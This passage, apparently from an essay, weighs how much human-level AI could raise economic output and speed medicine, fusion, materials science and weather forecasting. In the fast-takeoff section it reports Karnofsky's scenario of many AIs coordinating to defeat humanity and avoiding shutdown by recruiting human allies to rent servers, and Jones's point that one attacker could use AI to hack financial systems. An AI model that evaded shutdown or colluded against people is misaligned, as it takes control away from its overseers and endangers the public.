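More thinking doesn't automatically mean more output. Jones and Tonetti treat production as a set of tasks that are all necessary, and call the bottlenecks weak links. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

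Suppose machines make output unlimited in some tasks. Let s be those tasks' share of the economy's total costs, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If everyone else stays in the same job, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this limit is 1/(1 − s), the same as for Thorstad's algorithm, only part of which can be sped up. If machines make output unlimited in half the tasks, total output doubles.

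People whose tasks were automated can move to the other half of the tasks and speed them up. A simplifying assumption is that people originally did all the tasks and were equally productive at each. If half the tasks no longer need anyone, the remaining tasks get twice as many workers and output doubles a second time. The general multiplier becomes (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)), as in Tadepalli's model of research, or 1/(1 − s)² when σ is 0.5.

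| Share of tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so by this reckoning, unlimited software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. If that share were 90 percent, the gains would be large, though still limited. A hundredfold increase in output over ten years would take between six and seven doublings, or one about every 18 months.

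The answer is sensitive to σ, which Jones and Tonetti lowered from 0.5 in an earlier version of their paper to 0.3 in the March 2026 version. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes their forecasts, a later version uses 0.2, which makes the weak links even more restrictive.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread. If it continues as it has in American business since 1950, average income in 2060 will be only 13 percent higher than on the current trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, annual growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. To estimate past automation, they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this measurement "heroic", and their conclusions are only as reliable as ChatGPT's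 answers. They estimated that the productivity of machines in business grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people, but this gap almost disappeared when they halved ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation had spread.

### Robots and the last weak links

Karnofsky's human-level system can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Jones and Tonetti suppose that about a third of American output pays for such work. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, an unlimited supply of this work would raise total output by 50 percent, or by 125 percent if all the displaced workers moved to other tasks. If σ is 0.3, the gains would be about 19 and 78 percent. Copies that work only through computers could therefore do little more than double output, unless their research also made the remaining tasks more productive.

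Robots change this much more than extra copies do. If machines could do every task, s would be 1 and the formula would set no limit. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and in their computer-industry scenario growth explodes and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If even 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people themselves become more productive. The infinite income is an artefact of the model, which doesn't include limits such as energy and land.

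A ceiling at the human level doesn't prevent machines from automating these last tasks. A task remains a weak link only while machines are worse or more expensive at it than people, and machines could be just as good without exceeding the ceiling. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. A skilled robot could do the wiring. Customers might insist on a human teacher or footballer, but few other industries depend on football matches.

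The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and that annual growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's later version. Energy would then be a more important weak link than human labour, according to the blog. The forecast assumes that the trend in METR's time horizons will continue into physical work, which is a big assumption because those tests use tasks done on a computer. The blog also treats robot hardware as an ordinary engineering problem. That may be right, but ordinary engineering can take a long time, and factories would have to build huge numbers of robots.

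Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model itself. The model has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, though such workers could ease its main drag, the slow growth of human labour. It also spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would have good reason to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey has not built a model with these changes and admits that criticising a model is easier than building one. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, cites a model that addresses part of the problem. In that model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

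### Which fast takeoff survives the ceiling

A ceiling at the human level rules out a fast takeoff if that means a rapid rise in quality of thought. A rapid rise in total output or power remains possible, so premise 3 does not follow from the first two premises if "takeoff" also covers that kind of growth. Millions of fast copies could even count as a speed or collective superintelligence under Bostrom's categories.

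Christiano's economic test is harder to pass. Copies could start work within days of the end of training because the computers would already exist. But on the estimates above, unlimited work at a computer would probably not double output in a year. Robots could raise output further, but only as fast as factories produced them. At Bayesian Investor's 30 percent, output doubles in about 2.6 years, so a few years at that rate would make the takeoff "slow" in Christiano's sense. Jones and Tonetti's explosion would probably be slow too. In their rough approximation, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so output would double within four years before it doubled within one. Hanson's economy would pass the test only if monthly doubling arrived abruptly.

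The danger from many human-level AIs could rise faster than their economic output. Karnofsky argues that AIs with human-level abilities could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it, because they could come to rival people in numbers and resources. He expects a large population of them to find ways to avoid being switched off, for example by recruiting human allies to rent servers. The argument depends on the AIs wanting to defeat humanity and cooperating to do it, which a ceiling on intelligence neither supports nor rules out.

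Jones points out that weak links, which delay the benefits of AI, may make some of its risks arrive sooner, because an attacker only has to break one link in a chain, while producing more requires improving all of them. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Under the ceiling, that AI would be no better than the best human hackers, but the attacker could run thousands of copies at once and would not have to wait for robots.

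## Aging: from protein structures to treatments

Weak links also affect whether narrow systems can solve large problems. Aging is one of the problems that optimists mention most. The best example of the kind of system they hope for is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It far surpasses people at a task that matters to medicine, and biologists have used it long enough for economists to measure what changed.

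### What AlphaFold solved

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that helps determine what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Five decades of such experiments produced about 130,000 distinct structures, covering less than 0.1 percent of known proteins.

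Predicting a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids is hard because the chain can fold in so many ways. In 1969, the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying 10¹³ shapes every second would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. AlphaFold avoids this search by comparing the protein with related ones from many organisms. Patterns in how their amino acids vary show which ones are probably close together in the folded chain, and enough of these clues leave few plausible shapes.

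Every two years since 1994, teams have competed in CASP to predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet released. Scores run from 0 to 100 and roughly measure the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions. CASP's assessors treat a score of 90 as matching experimental accuracy. Until 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and had more than 200 million in a free database a year later.

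No person can work out a protein's shape by looking at its sequence, so AlphaFold far outperforms unaided humans. Its advantage over laboratory experiments is in speed and cost. The CASP competition couldn't show an advantage in accuracy, because it scores predictions by how closely they match experimental structures. A prediction that corrected an experimenter's mistake would lose points.

AlphaFold 2 also left parts of the problem unsolved. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental structures, in which about a tenth of the amino acids that the program had placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. Proteins also change shape as they work, but AlphaFold 2 usually gives only a default shape, and a drug designer may need the shape a protein takes when a drug is attached. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, does predict how proteins fit together with other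 molecules. A doctor also cannot tell from a structure, however accurate, whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

### What researchers did with the structures

Laboratories kept solving protein structures by experiment at about the same rate as before AlphaFold. Many used its predictions as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data, a step that used to require a similar structure that had already been solved. By early 2024, researchers were using an AlphaFold prediction in more than half of the cases where no similar structure existed and they reported their starting point.

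Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on other research by comparing two groups among about 547,000 well-documented proteins. About 8 percent already had an experimental structure in 2021, so a prediction added little to what biologists knew about them. For the rest, the prediction was mostly new information. After the release, the number of papers on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to those with one, and by 2024 the gap was 35 to 40 percent. This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, but not that they made more discoveries in total, because the method measures only how attention shifted between the two groups.

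Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug research, where chemists test whether candidate molecules bind to a protein. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of these tests secret. Hill and Stein doubt that the reason is that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter most for medicine. An American government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of them. More likely, nobody yet knows what many of the proteins with newly predicted structures do in disease. Finding out takes experiments on cells and animals, so the effect on drugs may still come.

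Another study is more favourable. Google DeepMind (2025) reports its findings that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures, and that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite work linked to it. Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* acknowledges DeepMind's support for the study. Since the total number of structures hardly changed, part of the 40 percent difference may be because the most productive structural biologists were also the most likely to adopt AlphaFold. The lab's own *AI and science are colliding* describes the effect on patents and medicine as "moderate and mixed".

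### From a target to a medicine

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Developing a drug takes four main steps, which Hill and Stein illustrate with saquinavir, an HIV drug.

1. Biologists find a target, a protein that contributes to the disease. HIV needs an enzyme called protease to copy itself, and viruses without a working version can't infect new cells.
2. Chemists look for a molecule that attaches to the target, then adjust it until it fits well. This is where a structure helps most, because a computer can reject molecules that have the wrong shape.
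3. Researchers test in animals how the body absorbs and breaks down the molecule, and whether it is poisonous.
4. Doctors test it in people. Phase 1 trials look mainly at safety, phase 2 trials look for the right dose and signs of benefit, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients.

Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years. The HIV drug saquinavir took six, from the publication of its target enzyme's structure in 1989 to approval in 1995, because regulators created faster routes during the AIDS epidemic.

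Suppose a drug takes 12 years, five of them for discovery, and AI makes discovery instant. Development becomes

12 / (12 − 5) ≈ 1.7 times faster

This is the same kind of bottleneck that limited Thorstad's algorithm. Even a perfect discovery machine would leave seven years of testing.

Faster discovery also does nothing about failure. Only about one drug in twelve that enters human trials reaches the market. In round numbers close to the industry's recent record, the chances of passing each stage, and what happens to 100 drugs, are:

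| Stage | Chance of passing | Drugs left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 50 percent | 50 |
| Phase 2 | 30 percent | 15 |
| Phase 3 | 60 percent | 9 |
| Regulator's decision | 90 percent | 8 |

Drugs fail most often in phase 2 because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. If AI chose targets well enough to raise the phase 2 pass rate from 30 to 60 percent, the same 100 drugs would yield 16 medicines instead of 8, even if no trial became shorter. Companies would have to pay for twice as many phase 3 trials, but each would be as likely to succeed as before.

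In the long run, predicting trial results would matter more than instant discovery. Starting trials five years earlier brings each medicine forward by five years, but the number of medicines approved per year stays the same unless companies also test more candidates. Predicting every trial's result correctly would raise that number about twelvefold. AlphaFold is far from able to do this, because most of the uncertainty is about how a whole human body responds, and there is no database of 130,000 solved examples to learn from.

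### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how the two parts of the process compare. The disease is age-related, scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three or four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, had its software propose both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the industry's usual time from starting a project to choosing a candidate as two and a half to four years.

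*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports on a phase 2a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Three groups of 18 took 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, or 60 milligrams once a day, and 17 patients took the placebo. The trial mainly tested safety. In the treated groups, 72 to 83 percent of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on placebo. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, four of them while also taking an existing drug for the disease, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*.

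The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 60-milligram group (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 186) and fell by an average of 20 in the placebo group (−116 to 76). Both averages are uncertain because there were so few patients. A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference between the groups of about 119 millilitres, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 250. The drug may well work, but chance could also explain the difference.

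A phase 3 trial should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient's treatment in September and plans to enrol 320 people at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks each. The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well. Human trials began around the start of 2022, so getting from the first trial to approval would take eight or nine years. If the software had chosen its target and molecule instantly, patients would get the drug only 18 months sooner.

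A single drug can't show whether AI also improves the odds of success, since one in twelve drugs succeeds anyway. Insilico proposed nine new candidates in the first eight months of 2026, so a useful success rate may be available in the 2030s. All the evidence so far on rentosertib's benefits concerns one disease, and a twelve-week trial is too short to show whether patients live longer, let alone whether healthy people would.

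### Making old cells young again

A more direct approach to aging tries to reset cells. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi found four proteins, now called the Yamanaka factors, that turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Fully reprogramming cells in the body would be dangerous, because a heart cell that loses its identity can't beat and stem cells can form tumours. Partial reprogramming uses fewer factors or a shorter treatment, and aims to make the cell work like a young one while keeping its identity.

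The factors are inefficient, with a success rate below 1 percent over several weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Partners with Retro Biosciences to Engineer Stem Cell Proteins with AI*. OpenAI therefore trained a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, and worked with Retro Biosciences, a company that works on aging, to redesign the proteins. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that the redesigned factors produced over 50 times more of the molecules that mark a cell's return to the stem-cell state than the original ones. The treated cells also seemed better at repairing DNA damage.

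This is impressive protein engineering, but the results come from cells in a dish. The 50-fold increase is in the amount of the markers, not necessarily in the number of cells that completed the change. The markers also show how readily a cell turns into a stem cell, which is useful for growing replacement tissue but is not a measure of youth. In a living body, where the treatment has to stop partway, stronger factors might even be harder to control. The work provides no evidence yet about effects on disease or lifespan.

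Partial reprogramming reached its first human patient in June 2026 (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). The treatment, ER-100, uses three of Yamanaka's four factors in their natural form, so its active ingredients come from ordinary biology rather than AI. David Sinclair, a co-founder of Life Biosciences, the company behind it, argues that aging comes largely from a reversible loss of epigenetic information, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. The company calls the trial the first chance to test this idea against human disease (Life Biosciences, 2026).

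The patients have damage to the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain, and these cells don't grow back. Doctors inject a virus carrying the three genes into the eye, and patients then spend 56 days taking an antibiotic that switches the genes on. In October, Life Biosciences reported on the first three patients, all with glaucoma. None had a serious side effect. In two of them, at least 28 percent of the points on a standard visual field test improved by more than 4 decibels.

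This trial measured sight, a real disease outcome, so it goes a step beyond the markers OpenAI measured in a dish. But three patients without a control group are very weak evidence, especially as people often score better on this test with practice. The eye is also unusually easy to treat because it is small and enclosed, and a single injection can reach the target cells. Treating a whole body would require reaching trillions of cells of many kinds, each of which has to stop at the right point.

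### Why curing diseases adds so few years

Even if one of these approaches led to a complete cure for cancer, life expectancy would rise by only about three years, because the people it saved would still have old hearts, lungs and brains.

A simple calculation shows why. In adults, the risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years. If medicine removes a share s of that risk at every age, each person faces the risk that somewhat younger people face now. The gain is

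extra years = 8 × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

Cancer causes roughly a fifth of deaths in rich countries. Larger cuts also bring surprisingly little:

| Share of deaths that medicine prevents at each age | Extra years of life |
|---|---|
| 20 percent (roughly all cancer) | 2.6 |
| 50 percent | 8 |
| 90 percent | 27 |

Actual life tables give a little more for cancer because it causes a larger share of deaths in late middle age.

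Slowing aging itself would have a much greater effect. If a treatment made the risk of death double every 8.8 years instead of every 8, starting at age 30, someone who would have died at 80 would gain nearly four years, more than from curing cancer. If the risk doubled only every 16 years, that person would live to about 114. No known treatment does this in people, but the potential gain is why researchers want to treat aging as one process instead of curing its diseases one at a time.

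Proving that such a treatment works is very hard. By a standard statistical formula, detecting a 10 percent cut in the death rate takes about 2,800 deaths. If 1.5 percent of participants die each year, as might happen at around age 65, researchers would have to follow about 40,000 people for five years. A trial of 40-year-olds would take decades because few people die at that age. Existing trials are much smaller and shorter. In *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (Zhavoronkov, 2026), Insilico's founder cites a review of 22 human trials of rapamycin, a drug that extends the lives of mice. The median trial had 38 participants and lasted about 12 weeks.

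### Whether a blood test can replace the wait

Researchers hope to avoid the wait by measuring biological age, an estimate of how well a body is holding up, with tools called aging clocks. *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews clocks that estimate biological age from proteins. *Translating cellular aging clocks into disease risk prediction* (2026) reports that one set of clocks, trained on 60,000 people, predicted brain disease, cancer and death up to 15 years ahead.

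A marker can predict death without being a good guide to treatment. Grey hair is associated with a higher risk of death, but colouring it doesn't lower that risk. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. The drugs did so, but a randomised trial showed that patients who took them were more likely to die.

Insilico ran into this problem when it tried to use clocks on rentosertib. Its researchers applied six protein clocks to blood from 42 of the 71 patients, and treated patients looked younger than those on placebo on all six. The Next Web reports that the effect was largest at week four in the group that took 30 milligrams twice a day, when the clocks trained on calendar age estimated those patients to be 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected.

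Referees raised serious objections to the study in its published review file. The clocks' typical errors at the start of the trial ranged from 5.4 to 16.2 years. By week 12, many of the readings had moved back towards their starting values. The clocks trained to predict death showed no effect in the 60-milligram group, even though that group's lungs had improved most. The analysis also left out anyone who had quit because of severe side effects. Above all, scarred lungs change the proteins in the blood, so a drug that helped only the lungs could make patients appear younger on the clocks.

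Zhavoronkov and his colleagues answered some of these points. They found only a weak link between changes in lung capacity and changes in the clocks, which counts against the idea that better lungs fully explain the clock results. But they accepted that a claim about aging would need trials in people without the disease, and they called the doubt about cause and effect "a fundamental limitation of all aging clock studies".

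A reliable aging clock would give researchers a quick score like the one Go programs learn from. But errors in the clock could mislead a powerful AI more than a weak one. An AI that searched millions of molecules for the biggest drop in the clock's reading might find ones that lower it only because of those errors, much as KataGo's attackers found positions that it misjudged. Blood pressure became a reliable guide because many trials of different drugs showed that lowering it also prevented strokes. Aging clocks have no such record, and building one would require the long trials that the clocks are supposed to replace.

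### Amodei's forecast and its critics

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the best-known optimistic forecast. He expects AI to bring about in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. That could include cures for most diseases and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150.

People who believe in a ceiling on general intelligence can't simply adopt this forecast, because Amodei bases it on millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, not on tools like AlphaFold. He describes this system as a virtual biologist that does everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots that carry them out. If systems stopped at the level of the best human biologists, large numbers of fast copies might still deliver part of what he expects. If only narrow programs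 were available, people would still have to do the rest of a biologist's work.

Amodei has two main reasons for thinking that biology can move so fast. A few broad discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, have driven much of its progress, and he thinks sufficiently talented researchers could make many more. He also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. The formula for trial size supports this, since a trial must record about 2,800 deaths to detect a 10 percent cut in the death rate, but only about 65 to detect a 50 percent cut. Regulators can also move quickly when a treatment is urgent and clearly effective, as they did with saquinavir and the Covid-19 vaccines.

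This answers the bottleneck argument well for diseases that kill quickly, but less well for aging. Even if discovery were instant, making the 12-year process ten times faster would mean fitting all seven years of testing into 14 months. Researchers can't show within ten years that a treatment given at 50 prevents dementia at 85, however well it works, unless they have a marker they can trust. Amodei recognises this, and guesses that reliable biomarkers of aging may be what the field needs most.

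His comparison with the past is also weak. Life expectancy nearly doubled during the twentieth century largely because far fewer children died, and that can happen only once. An American aged 65 could expect about 12 more years in 1900 and 18 in 2000. If the risk of death kept doubling with every eight years of age, curing diseases alone would have to cut that risk about 430-fold at every age to move the typical age of death from 80 to 150. So a lifespan of 150 almost certainly requires slowing or reversing aging.

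Nothing in physics seems to forbid much longer human lives. Bowhead whales can live for about 200 years, and Greenland sharks probably live longer. But these animals differ from people in many genes, and those genes have shaped their bodies from the start of development. Sceptics doubt that drugs could give an adult human the same advantage. A more intelligent system might find a way, but nobody knows how many separate changes it would take.

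Hill and Stein argue more modestly that even vast improvements from AI between basic science and the clinic would not guarantee large gains in approved drugs or human health in the short to medium run, because trials remain a bottleneck. Their evidence on AlphaFold is consistent with this, but it covers only the first few years of a single narrow tool, so it can't refute a forecast about machines that do the whole job.

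### What would count as solving aging

People use the phrase for several different achievements. The least demanding is a longer healthspan, which Contrary Research's *The Anti-Aging Therapeutics Boom* (2026) defines as the years a person lives free of significant disease or disability. People might stay well until 85 and still die at about the same age as now. Slower aging would go further and lengthen the time it takes a person's risk of death to double. Rejuvenation would return an old body to a younger condition.

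The most demanding goal for aging treatments is to stop the risk of death from rising with age. If everyone kept the risk of a healthy 30-year-old, about one in a thousand per year, people would live about a thousand years on average and die mostly from accidents, violence and infections.

Neither a change in an aging clock nor a cure for one disease would meet any of these standards by itself. The earliest convincing evidence would probably be a randomised trial in which one treatment delayed several unrelated diseases, such as cancer, heart disease and dementia. American researchers have proposed such a trial, called TAME, for the diabetes drug metformin. It would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. A trial that counts several diseases together can be much smaller than one that counts only deaths, and it measures outcomes that patients care about.

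## Energy and climate: better control, materials and forecasts

Clinical trials limit how quickly new medicines arrive. In energy, the slow steps are mostly construction, permitting and replacing equipment that still works. AI systems have made progress on three technical problems that come before those steps: keeping a fusion plasma stable, finding new materials and forecasting the weather.

### How a learned controller holds a plasma

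Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and it would damage any wall it touched. A tokamak, the most studied kind of fusion machine, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma inside a ring-shaped vessel.

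A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, but it drifts up or down more easily. Engineers normally calculate the currents in the magnetic coils in advance, then design separate controllers for the plasma's position and current. A further control loop estimates the shape during the experiment and corrects it. Engineers must redo much of this work whenever physicists want to try a new shape.

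Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced all these parts with one neural network and tested it on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). Their method has three steps.

1. Researchers write a reward function, which scores how close the plasma is to the current, position and shape they want.
2. The network practises in a simulator by trying different coil voltages. A larger network, the "critic", learns to estimate how much reward each choice will eventually bring. Only training needs the critic, so it can be too slow for real experiments.
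3. The smaller network then controls the real machine without further training. It sets the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

Because no simulator matches the real machine exactly, Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance during training and added delays and measurement noise. They also stopped a simulated run whenever the plasma entered conditions the simulator was known to model badly, so the network learned to avoid those conditions.

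In a basic test, the researchers aimed to keep the plasma's edge within 2 centimetres of its target, and the typical error was 0.75 centimetres. Their method of locating the edge is accurate only to about 1 centimetre, so even a perfect controller could hardly have shown a much smaller error.

The network also held a plasma almost twice as tall as it was wide. The plasma's vertical drift grew so fast that the controller could act only about seven times while the drift nearly tripled. In another experiment, the network kept two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel for the full 200-millisecond test.

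"Superhuman" is hard to define here because no person could adjust 19 voltages 10,000 times a second, so the fair comparison is with controllers that people design. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have held the droplets too, but only after a great deal of engineering. The clearest gain was saving engineers' time, which lets physicists try more shapes.

### Steering around instabilities

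A plasma in the right shape can still become unstable. In a tearing instability, the nested magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break, and heat escapes. This often leads to a disruption, a sudden loss of the whole plasma. A few disruptions could permanently damage the inner wall of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France.

High pressure produces more fusion but can also bring on tearing. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to handle this trade-off on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. It learned in a simulation that predicted the plasma's pressure and its risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward was

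reward = pressure, if risk is below k

reward = k − risk, otherwise

where k is the highest risk the researchers will accept. Suppose k is 0.5. A plasma with a pressure of 2.0, on the scale physicists use, and a risk of 0.4 earns 2.0. If the controller raises the pressure to 2.3 and the risk goes up to 0.6, the reward drops to −0.1. The controller therefore learns to push the pressure up until the risk gets close to k.

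In a comparison run, a conventional controller was set to hold the pressure at 2.3. Tearing began at 2.6 seconds and the plasma was lost at 3.1 seconds. With k at 0.5 or 0.7, the learned controller kept the plasma going until the planned end of the experiment by adjusting only the power of the heating beams and one aspect of the plasma's shape.

The most cautious setting, with k at 0.2, failed. The controller kept reducing the beam power until it reached a minimum that the researchers had set for other reasons. The prediction model could detect the instability 300 milliseconds in advance, but the controller couldn't reduce the power any further. Its training hadn't included this minimum. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and a handful of runs is too few to show how often the method would succeed.

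Researchers have since tried learned control on more machines and for more control tasks. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the TCV approach to DIII-D and uses raw magnetic measurements instead of first calculating the plasma's shape. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to shut a plasma down safely. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experiment on MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites similar work on two Chinese machines, EAST and EXL-50U, although the EXL-50U work relied partly on simulation.

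### From a stable plasma to a power station

Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a tokamak meant to be the first magnetic fusion machine to produce more fusion power than it takes to sustain the plasma. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes how the two companies are preparing for it. With a fast simulator called TORAX, they can run millions of virtual experiments and use AI to search for the settings that produce the most energy within the machine's limits. They are also training controllers to move the plasma's exhaust heat along the wall so that no spot gets too hot.

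This work was all preparation for SPARC, which had not yet run. In October 2025, the company expected to finish the machine in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company's planned power station, ARC, would supply 400 megawatts, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that it expects to connect ARC to the grid in the early 2030s.

Even if SPARC reaches its goal, a power station has to do much better. Suppose a plasma produces 50 megawatts of fusion power from 25 megawatts of heating, which counts as a net gain. If the heating equipment is 40 percent efficient, it draws 62.5 megawatts of electricity. A turbine that turned 40 percent of the total 75 megawatts of heat into electricity would generate only 30 megawatts.

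Better control could raise the fusion power and prevent damage, but other problems would remain.

- Fusion of deuterium and tritium releases fast neutrons, which gradually weaken the surrounding materials. Engineers have no source of such neutrons strong enough to test the walls of a power station over their full working life.
- Tritium is scarce. Producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power for a year uses about 56 kilograms of it, and the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. A power station would have to make its own from lithium, which nobody has done at that scale.
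- Fusion fuel costs little per unit of energy, but the machine is expensive. The price of the electricity would depend mainly on construction costs and on how many days a year the plant could run.
- Large tokamaks take a long time to build. Governments signed the agreement to build ITER in 2006, and its 2024 schedule puts the first experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

Construction is probably the slowest step for fusion. If the ARC plant ran 90 percent of the time, it would supply about a ten-thousandth of the world's electricity. Supplying a tenth would take nearly a thousand such plants, so fusion is unlikely to cut emissions much before the 2040s, even with perfect plasma control.

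### Predicted crystals and a robot laboratory

Better materials could improve batteries, solar cells and perhaps the walls of fusion machines. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. It judged 381,000 of them stable, meaning they should not break down into other compounds of the same elements. Researchers previously knew of about 48,000 stable crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

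On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders, examine the product with X-rays and choose the next recipe. The team reported that the robots made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Chemists criticised both results. In 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained rare radioactive elements that no manufacturer would want to use. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had made no new materials.

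Leeman and colleagues' main objection was that the predictions assume each kind of atom has its own fixed place in the crystal. In a real crystal, two similar metals may share the same places at random, so an ordered compound that looks new on a computer can turn out to be a disordered one that chemists already know. They thought this had probably happened with about two-thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes. The lab's robots could carry out recipes by themselves, but its software was poor at identifying what they had made.

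The same problem came up again in 2025 with MatterGen, a Microsoft program that designs crystals with requested properties. A laboratory made a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that the program had proposed, and its stiffness was within 20 percent of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that it was a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1972, and that it was in the program's training data.

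GNoME can examine far more candidates than any chemist, so it is superhuman at listing possible materials and estimating their energy. But stability is only one requirement. A battery material also has to conduct ions, survive thousands of charges, and be cheap and safe to make by the tonne. New materials often take a decade or two to get from discovery to market, so the lack of a well-known product by 2026 based on a crystal from the 2023 list is only weak evidence that the list is useless. The A-Lab was an attempt to speed up the slowest step, which is making and testing the materials.

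### Weather forecasts for a thousandth of the energy

AI has had a clearer success in weather forecasting, where predictions can be checked against the actual weather every day. A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. An AI model instead learns from about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next starting point.

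In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI model alongside its physics-based system, one of the world's best. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AI model was up to 20 percent better on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy for each forecast.

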